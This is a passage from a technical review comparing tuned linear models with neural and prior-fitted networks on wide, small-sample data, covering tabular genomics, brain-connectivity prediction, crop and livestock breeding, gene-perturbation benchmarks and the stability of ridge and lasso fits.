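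The large gain over TabPFNv2 may partly reflect how Kolberg and colleagues set up that baseline. López-García and colleagues later tested both networks on eight gene-expression tasks, including these five, and found average AUROCs of 0.963 for TabPFN-Wide and 0.937 for TabPFNv2. If TabPFNv2 had scored as low on the five shared tasks as it did in the table, its average over all eight could not have exceeded 0.881. López-García and colleagues used a version of TabPFNv2 that reads one feature at a time, which may explain the higher scores. In their tests, training on wide tables added about 0.03 to the AUROC, compared with 0.16 in the table.

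Prior Labs tested TabPFN-3 on six datasets, mostly from biology and medicine, with about 100 to 320 samples and 1,100 to 22,200 features. With 32 runs, TabPFN-3 had the best score in the comparison. An earlier version that receives up to 500 features per run could do slightly better with the same number of runs, which suggests that covering more features matters.

This test is weak evidence about linear models. Prior Labs names boosted trees and another prior-fitted network as its main competitors, and doesn't mention a tuned linear model when discussing the six datasets. Prior Labs also rescales the scores relative to the other methods, so they don't show the size of the AUROC differences.

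### A comparison that includes tuned linear models

In November 2026, López-García and colleagues compared TabOmics with other models on 46 classification tasks with 62 to 1,993 samples each. Most of the tasks have fewer samples than features. Their linear baseline was logistic regression with an elastic-net penalty that weights the absolute-value and squared parts equally. They chose the penalty's strength from five values by cross-validation on the training samples.

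The table gives the average AUROC. Each prior-fitted network's score is an average over eight runs. The first column covers 11 datasets from biology and text analysis, and the MLOmics and Shamir columns cover two collections of cancer data.

| Model | Mixed datasets | MLOmics | Shamir | All 46 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabOmics | 0.946 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.943 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 0.948 | 0.938 | 0.945 | 0.942 |
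| TabPFN-Wide | 0.942 | 0.930 | 0.943 | 0.936 |
| TabPFNv2 | 0.941 | 0.909 | 0.935 | 0.924 |
| XGBoost | 0.917 | 0.909 | 0.925 | 0.915 |
| Random forest | 0.927 | 0.905 | 0.920 | 0.914 |
| Elastic net | 0.936 | 0.894 | 0.916 | 0.910 |

TabOmics beat the elastic net on 41 of the 46 tasks. But on the mixed datasets, the elastic net came within 0.01 of TabOmics and did better than both tree methods. Very poor results on a few tasks lower the elastic net's average.

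The elastic net did worst on five tasks that predict cancer subtypes from copy number, the number of copies of each gene in the tumour. It averaged 0.731 on these tasks, compared with 0.877 for a single run of TabOmics. They account for about half of the overall difference between the two models. The average difference on the other 41 tasks is about 0.017.

A separate experiment in the same paper included logistic regression with a tuned ridge (squared) penalty on all genes. Its average AUROC on the eight gene-expression tasks was 0.957, compared with 0.963 for TabPFN-Wide and 0.972 for TabOmics with one run. These tasks are unusually easy because biologists defined several of the subtypes from gene expression.

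López-García and colleagues ran all the models themselves on the same data splits, which makes the comparison fairer than one that copies results from different papers. But they tried only five penalty strengths and one mixture of penalties, and they did not tune the two tree methods. The 46 tasks also share many patients, so the 41 wins are not independent.

The near tie with TabPFN-3.5, the successor to TabPFN-3, depends on the number of runs. TabPFN-3.5 receives up to 768 features per run, so eight runs cover at most about 6,000 features, and 29 tasks have more. It might do better with enough runs to cover every feature. It is also faster, taking a median of 3 seconds per data split compared with 65 for TabOmics.

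The design doesn't separate the effect of widening the synthetic tables from that of processing all features together. Training a version of TabOmics for equally long without widening would help separate them.

### BrainPFN: synthetic tasks built from real brains

BrainPFN, which Barbano and Wassermann released in November 2026, predicts people's scores on cognitive and other tests from their brain connectivity. The standard method in this field is kernel ridge regression. Samples are usually small. Barbano and Wassermann surveyed roughly 1,000 imaging datasets in a public archive and found that about 90% have fewer than 100 subjects.

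Connectivity patterns are hard to simulate realistically, so Barbano and Wassermann built the synthetic tasks from real ones. They collected about 7,700 connectivity matrices from roughly 4,900 people in 300 public studies. Each matrix covers 400 brain regions. They didn't collect any test scores for these people and generated artificial scores instead:

1. Choose 200 people at random as the labelled rows and 100 others as the test rows. Describe each person by 100 principal components, the combinations of connectivity features that vary most.
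2. Calculate a matrix K of the similarities between the labelled people. Each entry is exp(−γd), where d is the sum of the absolute differences between two people's components and γ sets how fast similarity falls with distance.
3. Draw a random weight for each labelled person from a normal distribution with covariance proportional to K⁻¹. A person's signal is the sum of these weights, each multiplied by that person's similarity to the labelled person it belongs to.
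4. Rescale the signal to variance 1, using another 200 people to measure its spread, and add noise with variance 3. The correlation between the signal and the final score is then 0.5.

If α holds the weights, the labelled people's signals are Kα, and their covariance is proportional to K K⁻¹ K = K. People with similar brains therefore get similar scores, which kernel ridge regression also assumes. With a fixed kernel and a known noise level, kernel ridge regression would give the best average prediction. In BrainPFN's tasks γ varies at random, so the network has to average over the possible values of γ.

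Giving the weights equal variances, instead of the covariance Barbano and Wassermann chose, reduced accuracy more than any other change they tested. They say their choice concentrates the signal along high-variance directions, but equal variances would produce signals with covariance K², which concentrates them there even more. The result therefore suggests that the synthetic scores also need enough signal along the lower-variance directions.

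The network has 4.7 million parameters and was trained on about five million such tasks. It then predicted real scores in four cohorts that were not in its training data: two from the Human Connectome Project (young adults and older adults), Cam-CAN, and AOMIC-ID1000. Each cohort has between 597 and 1,198 people.

The main analysis covers 85 targets for which at least one model's predictions had a correlation of 0.1 or more with the true scores. For each sample size, Barbano and Wassermann drew 20 random training samples in each of five data splits. With 20 or fewer subjects, BrainPFN was significantly better than ridge regression in all four cohorts. The tests may overstate the certainty because they compare only five splits with overlapping training data, but the advantage extended to nearly every target.

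The next table gives the average correlation for 34 targets in the older adults. The Gaussian process is a Bayesian method with the same kind of kernel as BrainPFN but no pre-training. The last column gives an estimate of how many subjects ridge regression would need to match BrainPFN, interpolated between ridge regression's results on a logarithmic scale.

| Subjects | BrainPFN | Gaussian process | Ridge | Subjects ridge needs to match BrainPFN |
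|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.154 | 0.136 | 0.112 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.215 | 0.187 | 0.159 | 19 |
| 20 | 0.278 | 0.247 | 0.222 | 40 |
| 50 | 0.337 | 0.314 | 0.297 | 80 |
| 100 | 0.375 | 0.364 | 0.355 | 130 |
| 200 | 0.396 | 0.399 | 0.403 | 180 |
| 800 | 0.460 | 0.468 | 0.488 | 490 |

In the young adults, the pattern was similar but the correlations were much lower. With 20 subjects, BrainPFN averaged 0.081 and ridge regression 0.060. A correlation of 0.081 means the predictions explain less than 1% of the variation in the scores, which is too little for them to be useful for an individual.

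Pre-training explains at most part of BrainPFN's advantage over ridge regression. In the older adults with 20 subjects, the Gaussian process closes almost half of the gap between the two by using a different kernel and averaging over many settings of the kernel and noise level. The rest of the gain may come from what BrainPFN learned about connectivity from its 7,700 matrices.

Other pre-trained networks did worse than ridge regression on the same kind of problem. Barbano and Wassermann summarise each method's correlations across all sample sizes in one number. For a combined cognition score in the young adults, it was 0.325 for BrainPFN, 0.298 for ridge regression and 0.241 for TabPFNv2, which was pre-trained on synthetic tables unrelated to brains. Three networks pre-trained on real brain scans scored between 0.017 and 0.265, although two of them have more than ten times as many parameters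 as BrainPFN. These three learned to summarise scans during pre-training and then needed a linear model fitted to the few labelled subjects.

### Where ridge regression overtakes BrainPFN

For most targets in the two Human Connectome Project cohorts, ridge regression overtook BrainPFN at about 150 to 200 subjects. It did so at 50 subjects when predicting accuracy on a working-memory task, but still hadn't at 800 when predicting scores on a test of matrix reasoning. In Cam-CAN and AOMIC-ID1000, it didn't overtake BrainPFN on any target, even with about 400 and 600 subjects respectively.

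BrainPFN may fall behind ridge regression on larger samples because it uses at most 100 principal components, as does the Gaussian process, whereas the ridge model uses up to 800. With fewer than 100 subjects this makes no difference, because the training sample doesn't vary in more than 100 directions. With 800 subjects, ridge regression can use hundreds of directions that the other two methods discard. BrainPFN was also trained on tasks with exactly 200 labelled people, so it may not make good use of more. This is a less likely cause, because the Gaussian process has no such limit and also falls behind ridge regression from 200 subjects on.

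The ridge model also had a fixed penalty of 1 for every target and every sample size. Barbano and Wassermann chose this penalty and the 800 components because they did best in preliminary tests. Using one penalty for all sample sizes may be reasonable, since the best penalty in the dense Bayesian model does not depend on sample size.

Using one penalty for all targets is harder to justify. If connectivity can explain 25% of the variation in one score and 4% in another, the ratio of noise to signal is 3 for the first and 24 for the second, so the best penalty for the second is eight times as large. A single penalty is likely to shrink the coefficients too little for the least predictable targets or too much for the most predictable.

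The harm is smaller when performance is measured by correlation, which doesn't change when all predictions shrink by the same factor. The penalty then affects the result only through how much it shrinks weak directions compared with strong ones.

With very few subjects, tuning might not help ridge regression at all. Barbano and Wassermann also fitted a Gaussian process using only the settings that best explained the training data. With 20 older adults, its correlation was 0.202, compared with 0.247 when they averaged over settings. Choosing a ridge penalty from 20 subjects could be similarly unreliable.

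With 100 or more subjects, cross-validation has more data, so a separate penalty for each target could improve ridge regression and move the crossover below 150 subjects. Testing this with the leave-one-out formula would take little compute.

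## Which models win on real data?

In genomic prediction and brain imaging, well-tuned linear models are hard to outperform. Neural networks sometimes do better, but usually by a small margin. In gene-perturbation experiments, the best model depends on how researchers measure error. Better information about the task, such as training data from close relatives of the individuals being predicted, often improves predictions more than using a more flexible model does.

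### Crop traits: a tuned network against GBLUP

Montesinos-López, Montesinos-López and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence meets genomic selection*, compared a fully connected neural network with GBLUP, which makes the same predictions as ridge regression on the markers. They used 14 plant-breeding datasets, all with more markers than lines (genetically distinct varieties or breeding candidates). Some datasets include several traits, giving 34 comparisons in total.

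For each trait, they searched for the best network settings over 250 rounds, using cross-validation within the training data. GBLUP estimated its variances under default assumptions. The table shows how often the network's predictions correlated more strongly with the measured trait than GBLUP's did in ten-fold cross-validation.

| Datasets | Lines | Markers | Markers per line | Network ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
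| Three wheat yield trials (EYT) | 775–964 | 2,038 | 2–3 | 11 of 12 |
| Six other wheat datasets | 1,277–1,403 | 78,606 | 56–62 | 5 of 6 |
| Maize | 722 | 54,113 | 75 | 0 of 1 |
| Wheat diseases | 438 | 11,617 | 27 | 2 of 3 |
| Groundnut and two rice datasets | 318–327 | 8,268–16,383 | 26–51 | 4 of 12 |

The number of lines predicts the winner better than the number of markers per line. The network was ahead in 16 of 18 comparisons with at least 775 lines, but in only 6 of 16 with fewer. GBLUP mostly did better on the three smallest datasets, although the paper's abstract says networks often did better "especially in smaller datasets". All the larger datasets come from wheat, so the crop may matter as much as the sample size.

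The differences are small. In the EYT trials, the network's correlation was higher by 0.029 on average, and in the three smallest datasets it was lower by 0.014. An EYT test fold has only 78 to 96 lines, so chance should make the correlation vary between folds with a standard deviation of about 0.08, which is at least as large as the gain on any single trait.

If both models predicted the same folds, much of this variation would affect them equally. Eleven wins out of 12 therefore suggest a small but real advantage in the EYT trials. But traits measured on the same lines aren't independent, and Montesinos-López and colleagues ran the cross-validation only once.

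Breeders often care most about finding the best lines. For one wheat disease, the network correctly identified 31% of the top fifth of lines, a relative gain of 40% over GBLUP's 22%. With about 44 lines per fold, the network found 2.8 of the top nine lines and GBLUP found 2.0.

Montesinos-López and colleagues attribute the network's successes to nonlinear effects in complex traits, but their results don't fit this explanation well. The network did better in 9 of 10 comparisons on traits they class as simple, such as plant height and days to heading, but in only 9 of 17 on traits they class as complex, such as grain yield and disease resistance. Kernel ridge regression with a nonlinear kernel can also fit interactions, so including it in the comparison would show whether the gains require a network.

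### Networks can predict from relatedness alone

Networks and GBLUP may perform similarly because they can use much the same information. In *Obscured-ensemble models for genomic prediction*, Saha, Morshedian and colleagues (2025) studied a network whose input is a list showing where a plant's markers match those of a second plant, together with the second plant's trait value. If the two plants have marker values (0, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 1), the network receives the list (1, 0, 1) but not the marker values themselves. It predicts the first plant's trait from each of many such pairs and averages the results.

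The data covered 459 canola plants with 16,166 markers and 324 lentil plants with 13,304 markers. The predictions still worked when the network received only 20% of the matches. In earlier work on the lentil data, such a network was about as accurate as an established network that receives the markers themselves.

GBLUP also predicts from similarity, although it reduces the similarity of each pair of plants to a single number. The experiment shows that a network can predict well without information about the effects of individual markers, but it doesn't prove that ordinary networks don't use those effects.

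### Predicting new flax populations

If predictions rely on relatedness, they should get worse when the new lines are less related to the training lines. Ordinary cross-validation doesn't show this because the training and test lines come from the same population.

*Genomic selection for seed yield enhances flax breeding efficiency* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models both ways: four linear models, three tree methods, six networks, two hybrids of ridge regression and a network, and one combination of several models. The study used default settings already tuned on flax data.

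In cross-validation, most models' predictions had an average correlation between 0.75 and 0.85 with measured yield. Two forms of ridge regression had the highest average, 0.84. Next, You and colleagues trained on sets of 293 to 378 lines and predicted four other populations, using 5,604 or 33,596 shared markers. The table gives the best result for each.

| New population | Lines | Best model | Correlation |
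|---|---|---|---|
| Lines from three crosses | 260 | Several networks and hybrids | 0.84 |
| Yellow-seeded breeding lines | 38 | GBLUP | 0.85 |
| Brown-seeded breeding lines | 61 | Boosted trees | 0.67 |
| Recent breeding lines | 252 | Fully connected network | 0.73 |

No type of model was best in every case. Each result is the best of many combinations of model, marker coding and training set, so the top results are probably partly due to chance, especially with only 38 lines. The linear models were often among the best and gave stable results. Some graph-based networks had correlations near or below zero on the yellow- and brown-seeded lines.

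The choice of training lines mattered more than the choice of model. Most models predicted the yellow-seeded lines better when trained on 295 recent breeding lines and parents than when trained on a historical collection of similar size. The recent lines were also genetically closer to the yellow-seeded lines.

Accuracy levelled off at about 2,000 to 2,500 randomly chosen markers, and in one population boosted trees tended to get worse beyond that. A likely reason is that nearby markers carry much of the same information. This overlap also makes the problem easier for ridge regression than you would expect from the ratio of markers to lines.

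### Livestock: two reviews, two judgements

Two reviews of animal breeding judge the newer methods differently. Morota, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in animal breeding and genetics*, conclude that deep learning doesn't consistently beat linear models and that its gains are often marginal. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From linear models to deep learning*, are more favourable and report typical accuracy gains of 3% to 10%. But they also count tree and kernel methods, while Morota and colleagues consider only neural networks.

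The next table shows some of the studies that Zhang and colleagues list. Each compared at least one neural network with GBLUP.

| Animals and traits | n | p | Best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs, one trait | 3,141 | 50,276 | Bayesian neural network |
| Pigs, one trait | 808 | 50,174 | Convolutional network, by about 3% |
| Holstein cattle, seven traits | 5,962–6,558 | 45,944 | Network that groups neighbouring markers |
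| Holstein cattle, behaviour | 4,511 | 57,600 | Networks, slightly |
| Beef cattle, three weights | 4,680 | 40,533 | GBLUP for two, random forest for one |
| Nellore cattle, feed efficiency | 1,024 | 305,128 | Support vector regression and multi-trait GBLUP |
| Broiler chickens, eight traits | 989–1,347 | 16,962–31,934 | Linear models for five |

The livestock results don't follow the sample-size pattern in the crop data. A network performed best with 808 pigs, while GBLUP performed best in most of the comparison with 4,680 beef cattle. Zhang and colleagues conclude that linear models do best on traits with high heritability and mostly additive effects, and that machine learning helps more when heritability is low or genes interact.

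Zhang and colleagues also mention gains of up to 25%. The only figure of that size in their list of studies comes from simulated data, where a convolutional network reduced prediction error by more than 25%. In the same study, the reduction on data from real pigs was about 3%, as shown in the table.

Which model does best can also depend on the measure of accuracy. Morota and colleagues observe that networks tend to do better on mean squared error than on correlation. In one study of broiler weight, a network had the lowest squared error but no higher correlation than the linear models. Breeders select animals by rank, so correlation is usually more relevant to them.

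Morota and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that fully connected layers have no built-in way to ignore uninformative markers. This agrees with the lower bounds for rotation-invariant methods on sparse targets. But it can't explain why networks fail to beat GBLUP, which is a form of ridge regression and has the same weakness. A more likely reason is that many traits depend on a large number of markers with mostly additive effects, so a network has little room to improve on GBLUP.

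### Brain imaging: a tie at very different sample sizes

Kernel ridge regression and three types of deep network performed about equally well on two cohorts in *Deep neural networks and kernel regression achieve comparable accuracies* (He, Kong and colleagues, 2020). The Human Connectome Project cohort had 953 people and 87,571 connectivity features, or about 92 times as many features as people. The UK Biobank cohort had 8,868 people and 1,485 features, or about six times as many people as features.

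The tie in UK Biobank shows that networks face obstacles other than a shortage of samples relative to features. Schulz, Yeo and colleagues (2020) reached a similar result in *Different scaling of linear models and deep learning in UKBiobank brain images*. They predicted age and sex from brain scans, and linear models did as well as kernel methods and deep networks even as the sample approached 10,000 people. On pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, the deep networks were clearly better.

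The brain data may contain nonlinear relationships that are too weak or noisy to learn from 10,000 people. Pre-training can help with far smaller samples, as it did for BrainPFN.

### Gene perturbation: what counts as a sample?

In a perturbation experiment, researchers raise or lower the activity of a chosen gene in living cells and measure the expression of thousands of genes. They train models on these results to predict the outcomes of experiments nobody has run.

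When predicting the effect of an untested gene, the sample size n is at most the number of perturbations, which can be far smaller than the number of cells. The dataset used in *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) has 299,694 perturbed cells but only 2,057 perturbations, so n is at most 2,057. More cells make the measured effect of each perturbation more precise, but they don't increase n.

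Here the thousands of expression values are outputs, not features as in the earlier examples, and the input identifies the perturbed gene. If the model has one yes-or-no feature per gene, the column for a gene that nobody has perturbed is all zeros in the training table, so the data can't determine its coefficients. To predict the effect of perturbing that gene, the model needs a description that relates it to genes already tested.

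### Seven deep models against addition

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven deep models in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. Five of the models were foundation models pre-trained on large collections of single-cell data: scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE. The other two were GEARS, which uses a database of known gene functions, and CPA.

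The first task was to predict the effect of activating two genes at once. The data covered 100 single genes and 124 pairs. Training used all the single genes and half of the pairs, so n was 162. One yes-or-no feature per gene gives 100 features, but an interaction term for every possible pair adds another 4,950. The 62 training pairs can't determine all those interactions without further assumptions.

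The additive baseline assumes that there are no interactions. It predicts

ŷ = y_A + y_B − y₀

where y_A and y_B are the log expression values after perturbing each gene alone, and y₀ is the value in untreated cells. If a measured gene has the value 5 in untreated cells, 6 after perturbing A and 4.5 after perturbing B, the prediction for both together is 5.5. The baseline doesn't use the 62 training pairs at all.

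All seven deep models had substantially larger errors than the additive baseline. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues measured error over the 1,000 most highly expressed genes and repeated the test on five random splits. Other gene subsets and a correlation measure gave the same overall result.

The additive baseline can't predict interactions, which are a main reason to use a more flexible model. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, or about 4%. None of the deep models identified them better than a baseline that always predicts no change from untreated cells.

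The no-change baseline can find some interactions because its prediction differs most from the additive one where the two single effects add up to a large change. A combined effect that falls short of the sum is easier to detect there. Most of the interactions the deep models predicted were also of this type.

### A linear model for untested genes

The second task was to predict the effect of perturbing a gene that was absent from the training data. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used the linear model

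Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

Y has one row per measured gene and one column per perturbation, and b holds each measured gene's average over the training perturbations. Each row of G describes a measured gene with ten numbers, and each row of P does the same for a perturbed gene. W is a 10-by-10 matrix fitted by ridge regression with a fixed penalty of 0.1.

In the basic version, G comes from the main patterns of variation in the training data. In P, each perturbed gene is described by its row of G, so genes that respond similarly to other perturbations get similar predictions. Each perturbation has only ten features, and there are only 100 coefficients to fit.

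On three datasets with 24 to 210 test perturbations, none of the deep models consistently beat this linear model or b alone, which predicts the same average response for every perturbation. This test left out CPA, which wasn't designed for the task, and scFoundation, which needed genes missing from most of the data.

The linear model with pre-trained gene descriptions from scGPT or scFoundation beat the average, but it wasn't consistently better than the version that used only the training data. A linear model whose P came from separate perturbation experiments consistently performed best. Those experiments used a different cell line for two of the three datasets and the same one for the third. Pre-training therefore helped when the earlier data closely resembled the new task.

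The comparison has some limits because Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues mostly used default settings, restricted fine-tuning to three days and had only four datasets. But they asked the models' developers to review the code, and Wong, Hill and Moccia independently found that a simple baseline beat the leading deep models (*Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, 2025).

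The choice of baselines helps explain why earlier results looked better. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, which introduced GEARS, compared it on single-gene perturbations with a no-change baseline, a linear model of gene regulation and CPA. The comparison left out a baseline that later proved hard to beat, the average response to the training perturbations.

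### Do the usual error measures hide what deep models learn?

Critics of these comparisons argue that models can score well on common error measures by predicting an average. *Needles in the Haystack*, a 2026 conference paper, attributes this to the fact that most perturbations affect only a few genes. An average prediction is then nearly right for most genes but wrong for the few that respond.

Suppose 20 out of 1,000 genes change by one unit and the rest don't change. A model that predicts no change has a total squared error of 20. Another model predicts a change of 0.8 for the 20 responding genes but is wrong by 0.2 for every other gene. Its total squared error is 40, although it predicts most of the response. If only the 20 responding genes count, the first model's error is still 20 and the second's is 0.8.

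Correlation can also be misleading. Researchers often correlate predicted and observed changes relative to untreated cells. If most perturbations cause the same stress response, the average response will correlate well with all of them. Viñas Torné and colleagues (2025) found in *Systema* that simple averages performed about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT on ten datasets. One remedy is to measure changes relative to the average perturbed cell, which removes the shared response.

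*Diversity by Design* (Mejia, Miller and colleagues, 2025) argued that scoring models on unweighted error, or on changes measured from untreated cells, can favour those that predict nearly the same result for every perturbation. A follow-up paper, *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (Miller and colleagues, 2025), tested 13 error measures on 14 datasets. A well-calibrated measure should score a positive control clearly better than uninformative predictions.

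Ordinary mean squared error often failed this test, while weighted and rank-based measures passed it consistently. On the well-calibrated measures, deep models beat the average, the no-change baseline and the linear model, but for pairs of genes they beat the additive baseline only in some cases. The reply is therefore stronger evidence against the result for untested single genes than against the result for pairs.

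Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) discussed the criticism in a talk in November. In their slides, *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, they acknowledge that a shared response raises the score of the average when researchers measure changes from untreated cells. But they point out that scoring only the genes that change most leaves out all the negative examples.

In the example with 1,000 genes, a model that predicts a one-unit change in every gene would have no error if the measure counted only the 20 genes that respond, but it would be useless for finding out which genes those are. A weighted measure suits a researcher who wants to know the size of the main effects, while an unweighted one also penalises false alarms. Reporting both would show which kind of mistake a model makes.

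The dispute remains open, according to *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review that recommends choosing measures that suit the intended use. Palla writes in *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded* that commonly used measures mainly assess the average shift in expression. They therefore reveal little about whether a model predicts how individual cells differ.

### What newer benchmarks and models add

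Part of the disagreement may come from mixing easy and hard perturbations. *Where Simple Baselines Fail*, another 2026 conference paper, measured how much of the predictable response a simple baseline captures. Across nine datasets, baselines nearly solved about 40% of the evaluations. A deep model can add little on those evaluations, so overall averages may hide gains on the harder ones.

Results also depend on how the dataset is selected. In *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, Sun, Zhu and Chen predicted outcomes such as whether a gene's expression rises or falls. A majority vote for each gene was right in 62% to 80% of cases on curated benchmarks but did far worse on the full, unfiltered data.

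In October 2026, Panagopoulos and colleagues compared six prediction models and two averages on six datasets with 86 to 2,393 perturbations, using default settings throughout. A random forest, which is a simple nonlinear model, did best overall when given each gene's known functions. It beat both the linear model and GEARS, a specialised neural network. A random forest given gene descriptions from scFoundation came second.

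Panagopoulos and colleagues also found a flaw in a standard evaluation procedure. Many models predict one expression profile per perturbation, and the software copies it once for each measured cell. A statistical test then treats the copies as independent evidence. With 100 copies and 100 untreated cells, the test statistic becomes 7.62 times as large, so a negligible shift of 0.5 standard errors looks like 3.8.

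As a result, 67.1% of the predicted effects counted as significant, including some tiny ones. This inflates the number of genes a model appears to identify. When Panagopoulos and colleagues increased the number of genes they evaluated from 50 to as many as 4,000, the model with the highest precision changed in 86.7% of the tests. They used small numbers of genes for their main comparison, where the flaw has less effect.

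Linear models have also improved. In *How Far Can Linear Go?*, Sharma and Zelezniak (2026) predict how a perturbation will affect a new cell line from its effects in other lines. Their model, BiPert, represents each perturbation as a short vector shared by all cell lines, and uses a separate linear map for each cell line to turn that vector into changes in gene expression. BiPert beat existing methods that use no outside biological knowledge.

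A second version works with as few as ten measured perturbations in the new line. It starts from the average response in the other lines and fits a correction in terms of 30 patterns of gene activity. The correction has 31 unknowns for each pattern, so ten perturbations are too few to determine it. Ridge regression solves this by shrinking the correction, which pulls the prediction towards the average, a useful starting point, rather than towards zero.

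### Where each model won

The table summarizes the comparisons. The third column gives the studies' measured results. The last two columns are inferences from the theory and from how the models behaved, because no study directly measured how dense its target was.

| Task | Features per sample | Best model | Likely target | Useful structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops, 775 or more lines | 2–3 or 56–62 | Network, slightly | Dense | Relatedness |
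| Crops, up to 722 lines | 26–75 | GBLUP, slightly | Dense | Relatedness |
| Flax, new populations | 15–115 | No consistent winner; linear models stable | Dense | Closely related training lines |
| Livestock | 7–300 | Varies by trait | Dense, sometimes with a few large effects | Relatedness, position on the genome |
| Brain connectivity | 92 or 0.2 | Tie between kernel ridge and networks | Dense, with much noise | Similarity between people |
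| Pairs of perturbed genes | 0.6, or 31 with all pair terms | Additive baseline on standard measures | Mostly additive, few interactions | Effects of single genes |
| Untested genes | Depends on the gene description | Depends on the error measure; random forest in the October 2026 benchmark | Few strongly affected genes | Gene functions, other cell lines |
| New cell lines | About 3 with ten perturbations | Low-rank linear model, among methods without outside knowledge | A few shared patterns | Responses in other cell lines |

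## How stable are the fitted models, and how far can a reported score be trusted?

Ridge regression's predictions change little when one sample changes, if the penalty is large enough. Sparse methods lack this guarantee, though their predictions are often more stable than the set of features they select. With about 100 samples, a reported accuracy can easily be off by 6 to 10 percentage points, and using the test samples to choose features or settings can cause much larger errors.

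A fitted model can be unstable in three ways. Its predictions may change when we replace one sample, its selected features may change, or its results may change with the random seed, which is the number that fixes random choices such as a network's starting weights. A model can be stable in one of these ways but not in another.

### How much one sample can change a ridge prediction

Suppose we remove sample i and refit ridge regression. The coefficients change by exactly

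θ̂ − θ̂₋ᵢ = (X₋ᵢᵀX₋ᵢ + λI)⁻¹ xᵢeᵢ

where X₋ᵢ is the table without that sample and eᵢ is the sample's training error, yᵢ − xᵢ·θ̂, in the full fit. Every eigenvalue of the matrix in brackets is at least λ, so the prediction for a new case x changes by at most

‖x‖ ‖xᵢ‖ |eᵢ| / λ

In the three-feature example with λ = 1, removing the first sample changes the coefficients from (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) to (0, ⅓, ⅓). The prediction for (1, 0, 0) falls from 0.25 to 0, which is within the bound of 0.35.

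*Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) defines a worst-case version of this idea. A method has uniform stability β if removing any one sample from any training set changes the loss on any possible case by at most β. The paper proves that for ridge regression with bounded features and labels, β is at most of order 1/(λn).

They average the squared error over the samples before adding the penalty, so their λ is the λ used here divided by n. In terms of the λ used here, the bound is of order 1/λ, so adding samples improves it only if λ also increases.

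Stability matters because it limits overfitting. A sample's training loss is low partly because the model was fitted to that sample. Swapping it for another sample and refitting shows what its loss would have been otherwise, and the average difference is exactly the expected gap between test and training error. Bousquet and Elisseeff's bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

test error ≤ training error + 2β + (4nβ + M) √[ ln(1/δ) / 2n ]

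M is the largest possible loss. The bound is useful only if β falls faster than 1/√n.

The worst case is far too pessimistic for most new cases. In the earlier breeding example with 50,000 standardised markers and λ = 50,000, ‖x‖² is also about 50,000. In the worst case, where a new plant is genetically identical to the removed one, its prediction can therefore change by as much as the removed plant's training error. For an unrelated plant with independent markers, the inner product is typically about 224, so the change is about 0.5% of that error.

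### Why sparse methods can't be stable in the same sense

Suppose 100 samples have labels of 1 or −1. Feature A equals the label in every sample. Feature B does too, except in the last sample, where the label is 1 but B is 0.9. With a penalty of λ₁ = 20, the lasso gives A a coefficient of 0.9 and B a coefficient of zero.

If the last sample is replaced with one in which A is 0.9 and B is 1, the lasso gives B the coefficient of 0.9 and A the coefficient of zero. Adding 5,000 more columns of 1s and −1s wouldn't change either solution, unless one of those columns matched the labels exactly or was their exact opposite.

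A tiny change in one sample drops the prediction for a new case with A = 1 and B = 0 from 0.9 to 0. The drop would be no smaller with a million samples. Ridge regression on the two features with λ = 10 gives coefficients of 0.477 and 0.476. The same change to the sample only swaps them, so the prediction changes by 0.001.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, proved that no method that encourages sparsity can be algorithmically stable, so the lasso isn't stable. In the two-feature example, the instability arises because a very small change in the data can switch which of the two nearly interchangeable features a sparse method gives all the weight to.

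The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that the lasso usually predicts badly. If A and B are both 1 in a new sample, both lasso models predict 0.9. Their predictions differ only when A and B differ, which is rare if the two features are as closely related in new data as in the training data.

Xu and colleagues also proved that the lasso is robust to a different disturbance, errors in measuring the features. Suppose each column of the table may be wrong by an error vector of length at most c, and we want the coefficients with the smallest worst-case error. The worst disturbance shifts every column so as to enlarge the residuals, which adds c|θⱼ| for each feature. The problem therefore becomes to minimise

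‖y − Xθ‖ + c Σ|θⱼ|

This is the lasso, except that the first term isn't squared, which changes only the scale of the penalty. If we instead limit the total size of the disturbance across the whole table, the penalty becomes c‖θ‖, which gives ridge regression at some value of λ. So a lasso model can be robust to measurement noise and still change completely when one patient leaves the study.

### Which features appear again and again

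Suppose a disease depends on ten biological processes and each process has five nearly interchangeable genes. The lasso tends to select one gene per process. If the selection for each process is random, two fits to different samples share only two of their ten genes on average, even though they predict almost equally well. The genes selected in a single fit are therefore weak evidence about which genes matter.

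Stability selection, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced in 2010, refits the model on many random halves of the data and keeps only the features that appear in at least a share π of the fits. If each fit selects q features on average, the expected number of irrelevant features it keeps is at most

q² / ((2π − 1)p)

With 5,000 features, 20 selected per fit and π = 0.9, the upper bound on the expected number of irrelevant features selected is 0.1. Lowering π to 0.6 raises the bound to 0.4. The bound assumes that all irrelevant features are equally likely to be selected and that the method does at least as well as random guessing. The first assumption is doubtful for genes, because an irrelevant gene that correlates with a relevant one gets selected more often than other irrelevant genes.

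Stability selection can also miss real signals. In the example with ten processes, each gene appears in about a fifth of the fits, so none of the 50 genes passes the cut-off. Counting how often each group appears would solve this, but the researcher has to define the groups first.

### What averaging can and can't remove

Suppose we fit m models whose predictions each have variance v, and any two of them have correlation ρ. The average of their predictions has variance

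v [ ρ + (1 − ρ)/m ]

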